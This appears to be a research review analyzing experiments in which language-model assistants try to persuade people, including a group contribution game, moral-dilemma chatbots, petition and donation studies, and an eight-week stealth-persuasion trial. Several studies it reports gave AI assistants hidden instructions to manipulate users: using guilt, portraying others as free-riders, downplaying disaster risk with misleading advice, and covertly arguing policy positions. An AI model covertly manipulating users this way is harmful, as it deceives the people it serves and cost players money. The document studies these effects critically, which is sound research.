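A selfish player gains by filling the gap between the others' total and 30 tokens only if that gap is smaller than 8. If the others give less than 22, or have already reached 30, the player should give nothing. But players could not talk to each other and learned the group's total only after each round, so they had to guess which situation they were in. An assistant could change how much they gave just by changing that guess.

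Tokens above the threshold are also wasted, because the game does not multiply them. A group that contributes 35 tokens is no safer than a group that contributes 30, and its members earn less. A higher average contribution therefore benefits the group only when it helps the group reach the threshold.

### Pledge, conversation and revision

In the control condition, players had 30 seconds to make a single contribution. In the other five conditions, they first entered a pledge, then read a message or talked to an AI assistant, and finally confirmed or changed the pledge. Everyone in a group was in the same condition.

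The static message came in five versions, which players saw in random order over the five rounds. All recommended high contributions for practical reasons, such as making up for people who gave little or leaving a safety margin, and none gave a moral reason.

In the four AI conditions, the language model received the player's pledge and earlier contributions. The cooperative AI had instructions to "subtly influence" the player to contribute more in the current round and in future ones, and the selfish AI had instructions to do the opposite. Each had a general version and a personalized one.

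The personalized version used the player's social value orientation, which the researchers measured before the game with nine hypothetical choices. In one of them, players could give $480 each to themselves and a stranger, take $540 and give the stranger $280, or take $480 and give the stranger $80. The researchers classed players as cooperative if they chose equal amounts at least six times, individualistic if they chose the most for themselves that often, and competitive if they chose the biggest lead over the stranger that often. No players were classed as competitive.

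These are the results over all five rounds:

| Condition | Games | Players | Thresholds met per game | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 241 | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Static message | 51 | 207 | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 50 | 217 | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalized | 52 | 199 | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 50 | 206 | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
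| Selfish AI, personalized | 52 | 213 | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative AI helped groups reach the threshold about one more time in every two games. The static message made almost no difference overall. Groups with the personalized selfish AI reached the threshold about half as often as groups in the control condition.

Personalization made the selfish AI more effective, but over the whole game the general version of the cooperative AI did slightly better than the personalized one on every measure in the table.

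The selfish AI's instructions were to maximize the player's personal earnings, but players who talked to it earned 14 to 19 cents less than the control group. One player in a generous group could have gained by following its advice, but when everyone in the group received the same advice, they usually all lost.

### Fading and lasting effects

Møller and colleagues found that in round 1, the personalized cooperative AI raised contributions and success rates the most, followed by the general version and then the static message. After round 1, only the selfish AI's effects remained significant. They conclude that cooperative persuasion is short-lived and that selfish persuasion lasts much longer.

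The cooperative AI's later conversations no longer made a clear difference, even though the assistants kept arguing in every round. The effect of the moral messages between people that Dal Bó and Dal Bó studied also faded, but their players had read the message only once.

The cooperative effect also probably did not disappear after round 1. Groups with the general version met 0.54 more thresholds per game than control groups. A group can meet only one threshold per round, so round 1 could account for the whole difference only if its success rate were 54 percentage points higher than in the control condition. More likely, part of the benefit came in later rounds and was too small to detect in any one of them.

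A rough calculation supports this. Over the whole game, control groups reached the threshold in 75% of rounds and groups with the general cooperative AI in 86%. If those were the true rates in a later round, a test with about 50 games per condition would find a significant difference about one time in five. The same test would detect the general selfish AI's effect about two times in three and the personalized selfish AI's effect more than nine times in ten. So the selfish effect could look more persistent partly because it was larger.

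The game itself may also have made the selfish effect last. Contributions and results in one round generally influenced contributions in the next. Players whose group easily clears the threshold have a reason to give less next time. One player noted that the group had contributed 31 in total when the player gave 8, so 7 might still be enough. Players whose group falls far short have little reason to give more, because a single player often cannot close the gap at a reasonable cost.

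The selfish AI could also make its own predictions come true. It was instructed to describe the other players to cooperative players as free-riders who would exploit their generosity. Because everyone in a group had a selfish assistant, many cut their contributions, and the low total then seemed to confirm the warning. If only one player had received this advice, the others' contributions might soon have contradicted it. The study does not show how long the effect would last in that case, which may be more common outside the laboratory.

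### Who heard a moral argument

The instructions for the personalized cooperative AI varied by type of player:

- For cooperative players, it was to appeal to duty, fairness and group responsibility, describe higher contributions as leadership, and use "subtle guilt about disappointing the team".
- For individualistic players, it was to avoid group-oriented language and present contributions as insurance against losing their own earnings.
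- For players without a clear type, it was to try several approaches and see how they responded.

The general version had no instructions about which arguments to use, so it may have mixed moral and practical ones.

The researchers averaged each player's contributions and analyzed cooperative and individualistic players separately. Cooperative players advised by either version of the cooperative AI did not contribute significantly more than those in the control condition, even though the personalized version was meant to give them arguments about duty. Only the selfish AI changed how much they gave. Among individualistic players, the personalized cooperative AI, which used arguments about self-interest, raised contributions significantly.

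This does not show that moral arguments fail, because the researchers gave moral arguments only to cooperative players and arguments about insurance only to individualistic players. Any difference could therefore come from the type of person or the type of argument. Cooperative players may also have heard enough moral reasons in everyday life that hearing more from a chatbot added little.

Another possibility is that cooperative players were already giving as much as seemed sensible. But social value orientation was only weakly related to contributions in this experiment, and the estimates were very uncertain because one type was much more common than the other. The results by type are therefore tentative. Finding a significant effect in only one group also does not prove that the effects differ between groups.

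Researchers could test moral framing by randomly assigning both kinds of players to an assistant that talks about duty or to one that talks about protecting earnings. Both assistants would need to suggest the same contribution and talk for the same length of time. Møller and colleagues tested whether persuasive assistants can change behavior in a group game, and their evidence on that question is much better than their evidence on moral framing.

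Selfish persuasion also relied partly on non-moral arguments. Møller and colleagues call it exculpatory framing, after the excuses in Bénabou and colleagues' theory, but the arguments it gave cooperative players were mainly about what the others would do. Someone willing to give 6 tokens if others do the same can give 3 after hearing that others will cheat, without becoming any less moral. This may explain why selfish advice worked here when Hillenbrand and Verrina's selfish stories did not change average giving. Their participants divided money in a dictator game, where there were no other contributors to distrust.

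### Why selfish advice did more

The selfish AI suggested larger changes than the cooperative AI. The cooperative AI typically suggested giving 1 more token, whereas the selfish AI suggested giving 2 or 3 fewer. Compared with the control condition, average contributions rose by 0.27 to 0.32 tokens with the cooperative AI and fell by 0.68 to 0.89 with the selfish AI. If the average suggested cut was about 2.5 tokens, contributions changed by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token suggested in either direction. This comparison is crude, since contributions also depend on earlier rounds, but it gives little reason to think people are naturally more receptive to selfish arguments.

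People pushed back more when the assistant suggested raising their contribution than when it suggested cutting it. They tended to answer suggestions to cut with strategic calculations. One player, for example, worked out that 7 tokens might be enough. A larger suggested increase might therefore have met more resistance and not produced a proportionally larger effect.

The selfish AI's prompt also told it to downplay the risk of disaster. For individualistic players, it included the line "80% is just a probability, maximize expected value". This is often poor advice, because expected value favors filling any gap smaller than 8 tokens. Some players may have given less because they believed something false about the game, rather than because they decided their own money mattered more than the group. The cooperative AI had no matching instruction to exaggerate the risk.

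Success rates exaggerate the asymmetry further because control groups averaged 6.30 tokens per player, only just above the 6 they needed. Suppose group averages follow a bell curve around 6.30, and 75% of groups succeed. If every group gave half a token more per player, the success rate would rise by 21 points, to 96%, but if every group gave half a token less, it would fall by twice as much, 42 points, to 33%.

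The success rate also had more room to fall than to rise. Control groups reached the threshold 3.75 times per game and missed it only 1.25 times, so a cooperative AI could have added at most 1.25 successes. The general cooperative version achieved 43% of this possible improvement and the personalized version 36%. The selfish versions eliminated 32% and 46% of the successes they could have prevented. By this measure, cooperative and selfish persuasion look about equally powerful.

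Some of the asymmetry could come from the presence of AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube found that people who could not use AI contributed less to a public goods game when they knew that other group members might consult it. If Møller and colleagues' players distrusted the advice others were getting, this would have lowered contributions in all four AI conditions, making the cooperative AI's effect look smaller than it was and the selfish AI's effect look larger. However, the two experiments are not very similar, since everyone in Møller and colleagues' AI conditions had an assistant.

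The selfish effect is still real. Bad design or bad intentions could plausibly produce an assistant that recommends large cuts and plays down risks, and such an assistant did serious damage in this game. But the results do not establish that selfish persuasion would be more effective than equally forceful cooperative persuasion.

### What the comparisons leave out

Control players had no conversation and chose only once, so a difference between them and the players with an AI could come from extra time to think, a second chance to choose or a better grasp of the rules. The assistants' prompts contained the rules, the threshold and each player's fair share, so an assistant could have helped people who had not understood the game.

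A second decision alone probably does not explain the cooperative AI's effect, because people who read the static message could also revise their pledges, and their overall results were almost the same as in the control condition. This is only a partial check, since reading a sentence takes less time and thought than a conversation, and the messages did not contain the same arguments that the assistants used.

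Comparing the cooperative AI with the selfish AI removes more of these differences, because both groups had conversations and second decisions. In the general version, players with the cooperative AI contributed 1.00 tokens more than players with the selfish AI, and their groups met the threshold 1.75 more times per game. In the personalized version, the differences were 1.16 tokens and 2.16 times per game. The direction of the advice therefore mattered, but this comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the cooperative AI, because the study had no assistant that discussed the game without recommending a higher or lower contribution.

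More people may also have dropped out of the conditions with extra steps. If every room started with five players, 93% of control players remained in the data, compared with 77% of players with the personalized cooperative AI and 81% to 87% in the other conditions. People who keep playing with a chatbot in every round may be more patient or conscientious than those who leave. The researchers lowered the threshold when someone dropped out so that the remaining players did not each have to contribute more, but this adjustment does not correct for differences in who stayed.

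The tests of average contributions also treat players in the same group as independent, which is a problem after round 1, as explained earlier. With about four players per group and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the true standard errors would be about 1.4 times those from a test that ignores the grouping. The large selfish effects would probably survive this correction, but weaker results might not.

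The researchers also used linear regressions to predict contributions, without adjusting the standard errors for the grouping of players. These models control for the number of messages a player exchanged with the assistant and the size of the player's revision. The assistant influences players partly through both, so controlling for them removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Longer conversations were associated with stronger effects, especially in round 1. But players decided how much to write, and those already willing to reconsider may have written more.

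### Other AIs in cooperation games

Møller and colleagues contrast their findings with five earlier studies, which they cite as finding that AI had limited or no effect on cooperation. They say the assistants in those studies prompted strategic reasoning or filled gaps in knowledge. If so, the studies did not test moral appeals, and their results do not show that moral appeals fail.

In *Norms in Conflict* (2026), Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues conclude that AI advisers fail to improve human coordination. Møller and colleagues cite it as an example of AI that tries to solve an information problem. Brito, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) report that assistant robots with an agenda encouraged uncooperative behavior. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (2025), Shen, Karpus and colleagues studied unequal AI assistance rather than whether an adviser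 can persuade a whole group.

The remaining two are more informative about what an AI's words can do.

#### An AI partner that states its rule

The revised version of *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a large positive effect, but the AI was a partner in the game, not an adviser. Students played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Some students could chat with the AI once before each game, some before every round, and some not at all. A fourth group chatted with human partners before every round.

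| Partner and communication | Students | Share of rounds in which students cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

The original version, from March 2026, had no control group without chat. It compared a single chat with a chat before every round and found no detectable difference, which is probably why Møller and colleagues counted it among the weak results. Comparison with the new control group shows that chatting can have a large effect even when repeating the chat before every round adds almost nothing.

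The AI cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games without chat, and being able to talk did not make it more cooperative. Students who could not talk to it cooperated in the first round only 50% to 65% of the time. When students could chat, they apparently learned from the conversation what to expect. With a single chat before each game, 98% of the AI's contributions contained an identifiable rule for the whole game, compared with 21% of the students'. The AI's most common rule was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move.

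The messages were mostly practical, and many discussed payoffs, promises and punishment. Anwar and Georgalos sorted them into twelve categories, none of which was moral argument, so some moral language could have gone uncounted. Promises may also have had moral force, since many people feel obliged to keep their word. But the simplest explanation is that people cooperated because a partner with a clear rule made cooperation safe and profitable.

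The size of the effect is a little uncertain because the students without chat were in Birmingham and those who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and instructions at both universities and expected no difference between them. Location alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points, but random assignment at a single site would have been more convincing.

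#### Reminders from a bot

The AI gave no moral appeals in the experiment by Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, either. Pat the Bot was a simple scripted character that displayed facts about a game. Players were farmers who received 5 coins a year for 15 years and could pay into a fund to stop a pest from spreading. The chance of stopping it in a given year was

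0.2 × coins in the fund / (1 + 0.2 × coins in the fund)

If five farmers paid 3 coins each, the chance was 75%. A farmer whose land became infested lost everything.

One group received reminders of the shared problem, such as that higher contributions made the pest less likely to spread. A second group received information about strategies and their consequences, including that a contribution affected their own bonus. A third group received both kinds of message, and a control group never saw the bot. Participants believed they were playing with four other people, but these were computer programs that contributed about 3 coins a year on average. The spread of the pest was also fixed in advance.

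In the years right after a message, participants reminded of the shared problem gave 3.62 coins on average, compared with 3.22 in the control group and 3.13 among those given information about strategies. The amounts participants had left at the end of the game did not differ significantly among the four groups. Renoux and colleagues conclude that the reminders worked, but only for a short time.

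The reported numbers don't clearly support this pattern. Each participant received 80 coins in total, so the amount they gave can be worked out from what they had left. Participants who got reminders of the shared problem gave about 5.2 coins more over the whole game than the control group. About 2.4 of these coins came from the six years that followed a message. The rest came from the other nine years, so the average difference per year was nearly as large when there had been no message the year before.

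The evidence for the immediate effect is also weaker than it seems. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. With 76 and 51 participants, the test statistic cannot exceed 76 × 51 = 3,876, but the reported value is 61,072.5. This is only possible if each participant's six decisions were counted as separate observations. The comparison of final amounts used one number per participant and found no significant difference. The reminders may have had a small effect throughout the game or none.

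The researchers also excluded 75 people whose answers to questions at the end suggested they had not understood the rules. This left 76 and 85 participants in the two groups that received reminders of the shared problem, but only 51 and 53 in the other two. The reminders repeated the rules, so they may have helped more people pass the questions. If so, the four groups were no longer fully comparable after the exclusions.

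#### Human advice and AI advice

The source of advice may matter as well as its content. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) compared advice from people with advice from generative AI in a public goods game, a dictator game and a stag hunt, each played only once. In a stag hunt, two players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Participants behaved more prosocially with human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

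The paper suggests that AI advice may seem less empathetic, or may give people "moral wiggle room", an excuse to act selfishly without feeling responsible. If the second explanation is right, people could find a moral appeal easier to dismiss when it comes from an AI than when the same appeal comes from a person. To test this, researchers would have to give participants identical advice and vary only whether it appears to come from a human or an AI. Otherwise, people may have preferred the human advice because it was better.

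## Moral conversation with people outside games

A conversation with a language model can change people's moral judgments, their opinions of a policy and how much they give to charity. Of these, only giving costs people money, and they pay only once. None of the experiments below asked people to keep paying into a shared pool while others decided whether to do the same.

### Twenty dilemmas

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned GPT-4o into two chatbots with opposing moral outlooks. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

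To measure people's own outlook, the researchers used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm serves a greater good, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it does too little good for either theory to accept it. The answers give two scores:

utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when they do little good − share rejected when they serve a greater good

deontological score = share rejected when they serve a greater good / (1 − utilitarian score)

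Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms that do little good and six of the ten that serve a greater good. The utilitarian score is 0.3 and the deontological score is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades this person to accept two more of the harms that serve a greater good, the utilitarian score rises to 0.5, while the deontological score falls only to 0.8.

In the first study, 124 people judged all the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one in two or three messages with one of the two chatbots, then judged it again. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both in the direction of the chatbot each group had talked to. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and by convention a difference of 0.8 is large. Two weeks later, when everyone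 judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is a little generous, since the deontological difference shrank by about 40%. They also conclude that people had internalized the arguments. This is plausible but hard to establish with this test, because people judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, and some may only have remembered their earlier decisions.

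The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarianism scores by 0.67 standard deviations and left deontology scores roughly unchanged.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination, and said how likely they would be to vote for each. This is a better test of whether the change reached beyond the dilemmas, but the main results are indirect effects:

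indirect effect = chatbot's effect on the deontological score × association between that score and the policy rating

For the deontological chatbot, the indirect effect was negative for ten of the 11 agreement ratings and for all 11 voting intentions. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effects. Each indirect effect is the chatbot's effect on moral scores multiplied by the association between those scores and policy support. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the first part. People with high deontological scores may dislike these policies for other reasons, such as religion, so a negative indirect effect doesn't show that the chatbot lowered support overall.

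If the result is right, it is evidence against the idea that a stronger sense of duty leads to more cooperation. Mandatory vaccination and quarantine require each person to accept a burden for everyone's benefit, and both were among the policies for which the effect was negative. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to endorse any new policy that might violate a moral rule.

Neither study measured behavior. The dilemmas also involved harm to other people, not to the participant. Whether a person accepts that one stranger should die to save five is weak evidence of whether they would give up their own money for a group.

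### Other people's misconduct

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight short scenarios, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants used nine-point scales to rate how immoral each act was and how severely the person deserved to be punished. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their immorality ratings. For the other four, they had unrelated conversations with a neutral chatbot.

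The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. These are the average immorality ratings:

| Scenarios | People | Before | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

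Teng and colleagues report that the changes persisted and grew over the two weeks. The ratings support persistence, but the small further change after the conversation was not statistically significant. The claim of growth is based on standardized effect sizes, and the paper gives the largest of these as 2.069 in one place and 2.269 in another.

A bigger worry is regression to the mean, which would move extreme ratings toward the middle of the scale, the same direction the chatbot always argued. The stable average for the neutral chatbot is weak evidence against this, because those scenarios included both high and low first ratings, and their movements toward the middle would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most convincing comparison would be with neutral scenarios that the same people had first rated just as high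 or low.

Punishment ratings changed much less consistently. The overall effect was small right after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later, although by then ratings had risen in the scenarios where the chatbot had argued for strictness. So people can come to see an act as worse without clearly wanting harsher punishment for it. The study did not measure behavior, and participants judged strangers' conduct rather than deciding how to act themselves.

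### Moral values against facts

The largest comparison of persuasion techniques concerns political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, carried out the research with several universities.

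The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. The effects below are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the basic prompt. For four of the strategies, the table gives an upper limit, because their effects can't be larger than that of the second-best strategy, which was 1.37 points.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect relative to basic prompt |
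|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | +1.37 at most |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +1.37 at most |
| Debate | Use rhetoric found in British parliamentary debates | +1.37 at most |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the other techniques | +1.37 at most |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
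| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the listener's core moral values | Below 0 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | Below 0 |

Moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than a basic prompt that gave the model no strategy. The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with a control group, so moral reframing could have done somewhat worse and still had a sizable effect.

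Moral reframing is narrower than moral framing. It means finding out what a particular listener cares about and fitting the argument to it, for example by presenting environmental protection to a patriot as loyalty to the country. An appeal to fairness that ignores the listener's values would not count.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information strategy to the number of factual claims the model made. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Exploring someone's values leaves less of the nine-minute conversation for such claims, which may be why moral reframing and deep canvassing both did badly.

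More claims also meant more errors. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

It is uncertain whether facts would beat moral appeals in a cooperation game. Most people know little about most of the 707 political positions, so a chatbot can tell them a lot. But players in a public goods game have already read the rules and payoffs. The main thing they don't know is what the others will do, and a persuader usually doesn't know that either.

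### Signing a petition

A change of mind and a change in behavior can each happen without the other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models urge 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

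Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), an article about a review that AISI published in December 2026, gives the change as roughly 21% to 40%.

AISI's review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), covers two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The petition figures Faisal cites come from the same 14,779 people, so they do not independently confirm the result.

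The first experiment also gave people a bonus they could share with the organization behind the petition. Donations rose by 8 pence, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus, although the model's instructions were to get a signature. Some of the effect therefore carried over to a second request in the same session.

In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue changed their attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act increased signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies increased it by 23.7. None of the strategies was a plain moral appeal. The closest were probably asking people to imagine their regret if they did nothing and addressing them as the kind of person who acts.

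Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.18 across eight strategies). With so few strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, which is also imprecise. The reversal for information is more useful evidence than either correlation.

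Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who did, which helps explain the difference. A conversation can apparently get sympathizers to do something they already approved of. A study that measured only moral judgment or opinion would miss that effect, because the sympathizers' answers would hardly change.

### Giving away part of a £1 bonus

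In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could raise more money than professional fundraisers. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

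| Persuader | People | Extra donation compared with a neutral conversation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect is uncertain, but the gap of 14.7 pence is well established. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

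The format did not suit the canvassers well. They had to type every message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text, while the AI answered almost immediately. The result is weak evidence of how canvassers and the AI would compare in door-to-door conversations.

The sums are also very small. Capraro and colleagues raised donations by 6 to 10 percentage points of a 50-cent fee by asking people a single question about what is morally right, about as much as the canvassers achieved here in ten minutes. The comparison is rough because the people and charities were different, but it suggests that small gifts out of money people have just received are fairly easy to influence.

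The AI's appeal may not count as moral persuasion. Telling people what a donation achieves raises e in the formula from Bénabou and colleagues, but it is different from asking them to care more about the good the donation does.

### Whether more information explains the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuades better than people because it delivers more information. Their best evidence comes from the paper's earlier experiments on opinions about British policy. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half.

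The researchers then slowed the AI down to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the length of theirs. Its factual claims fell from 37 to 12 per conversation. The unrestricted AI had beaten specially coached debaters by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale, but the restricted version only equaled them.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

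This is good evidence that the amount of text affects people's opinions, but slowing the AI and shortening its messages changed several things at once. People also felt less understood by the restricted version and enjoyed the conversation less. The drop was about twice as large for how much they learned and how strong they found the arguments, which fits the researchers' explanation.

The donation experiment, however, did not include a restricted AI. Its participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, and the largest difference was in helping them plan how to give. The petition study also found that giving people information about an issue was the weakest strategy for getting them to act. The AI's advantage in fundraising may therefore have a different cause from its advantage in changing opinions.

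The opinion changes mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The longest follow-up in the studies of moral judgment was two weeks, which may be too early to see most of the decay.

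### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Repeating an appeal could offset this decay, but only if people keep hearing it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants' assistants a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation.

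Eight weeks later, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the researchers count support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points.

Participants encountered very little persuasion over the eight weeks. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. On average, people had 3.0 conversations that mentioned it if the assistant argued for the policy and 1.8 if it argued against. These conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, which comes to very roughly 100 to 160 words per person over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

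Timing also favored the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterward. Among people whose assistant had a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations. Among those whose assistant had a chance within a week, it was 0.059. These people were not a random sample, but the pattern is consistent with the effect of a remark fading within days.

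Velez and colleagues found that people with more opportunities to hear the argument were no more persuaded. But the third of participants with the most expected opportunities averaged only 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The groups differed by about one short remark, so this is a weak test of repetition. The experiment is much better evidence that a chatbot rarely gets a chance to persuade in everyday use than that repeated appeals would fail.

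A smaller test before the main experiment supports this reading. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed to present social media favorably to some of them. The instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

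Some participants noticed the arguments about basic income. They were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Asking about persuasion directly is a better check of awareness than the ratings Teng and colleagues relied on. They had concluded that their participants were unaware of any influence because the participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them.

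The experiment again measured opinion, and it did not compare moral arguments with other kinds. Its relevance to cooperation is mainly practical. In the games described earlier, the researchers decide when each target hears an appeal, but users of an ordinary assistant mostly choose the subject themselves.

### When others can free-ride

Someone who gives 50 pence to a charity makes one decision. They don't see what other participants gave, and nobody in the experiment profits from their donation. A player in a repeated public goods game sees the others' contributions after every round and has to decide again.

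That difference can undo the effect of an appeal even if the appeal permanently changes what people value. Suppose a conversation convinces three members of a group of four that everyone should do their fair share. They each give 10 tokens in the first round, and in each later round they give the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. The fourth member never gives anything.

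Each persuaded player now sees two others giving 10 tokens and one giving 0, so in round 2 they give the average, 6.7. By the same rule they give 4.4 in round 3, 3.0 in round 4 and 2.0 in round 5. The three are still as committed to fairness as before, and would say so in a questionnaire after the last round. If the fourth player had followed the same rule, all four would still be giving 10.

A single gift would look the same in both groups, since it corresponds to the first round, and so would a moral judgment. A stricter judgment could even speed up the decline, because people who are more disgusted by free-riding may stop giving sooner to a group that contains a free-rider.

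Not everyone behaves like these three players. A utilitarian who cared only about the group's total would keep giving no matter what the others did. But in the four-player game described at the start, a lone free-rider would then earn almost twice as much as each giver. People in the donation experiment were asked for at most £1, once, so the results can't show how many people would accept such a disadvantage repeatedly.

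In real games, Dal Bó and Dal Bó's moral messages raised contributions sharply, but the advantage was gone by the last rounds unless players could punish each other. The weak results for punishment in the study by Teng and colleagues are therefore more important than they first appear. If a conversation makes people disapprove of selfishness but no more willing to act against it, it may not lead to the punishment that kept contributions up in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's experiment.

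Only the donation study included a second costly choice at follow-up. About four and a half months after the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision, even though there were still no free-riders to discourage participants from giving.

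## Simulated people as stand-ins for human targets

A simulated person is a language model prompted to answer as a human with a given profile. It can hold a conversation and fill in a questionnaire, so it can replace a human target in a persuasion experiment. In studies that compared the two, simulated people usually changed their answers much more than real people did, but some artificial targets were harder to persuade than people.

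### How researchers build them, and why

The profile can come from a real person. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used 3,309 profiles from the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Each profile listed one respondent's age, religion, political ideology, trust in other people and other characteristics, so the combinations were realistic. Researchers can also invent the profile, for example by having a program pick a name, age, career, hobbies and attitude to climate change at random. In both cases, the profile goes into the prompt and the model answers in character.

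An obvious reason to use simulated people is to save money and effort. In the role-playing experiment of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the researchers planned 200 games per condition but halved their target because so many participants dropped out. They then discarded 229 of the 413 games collected, mostly because participants' first choices did not fit the values they were supposed to act on. Simulated people do not drop out, and a researcher can run thousands of them in a short time.

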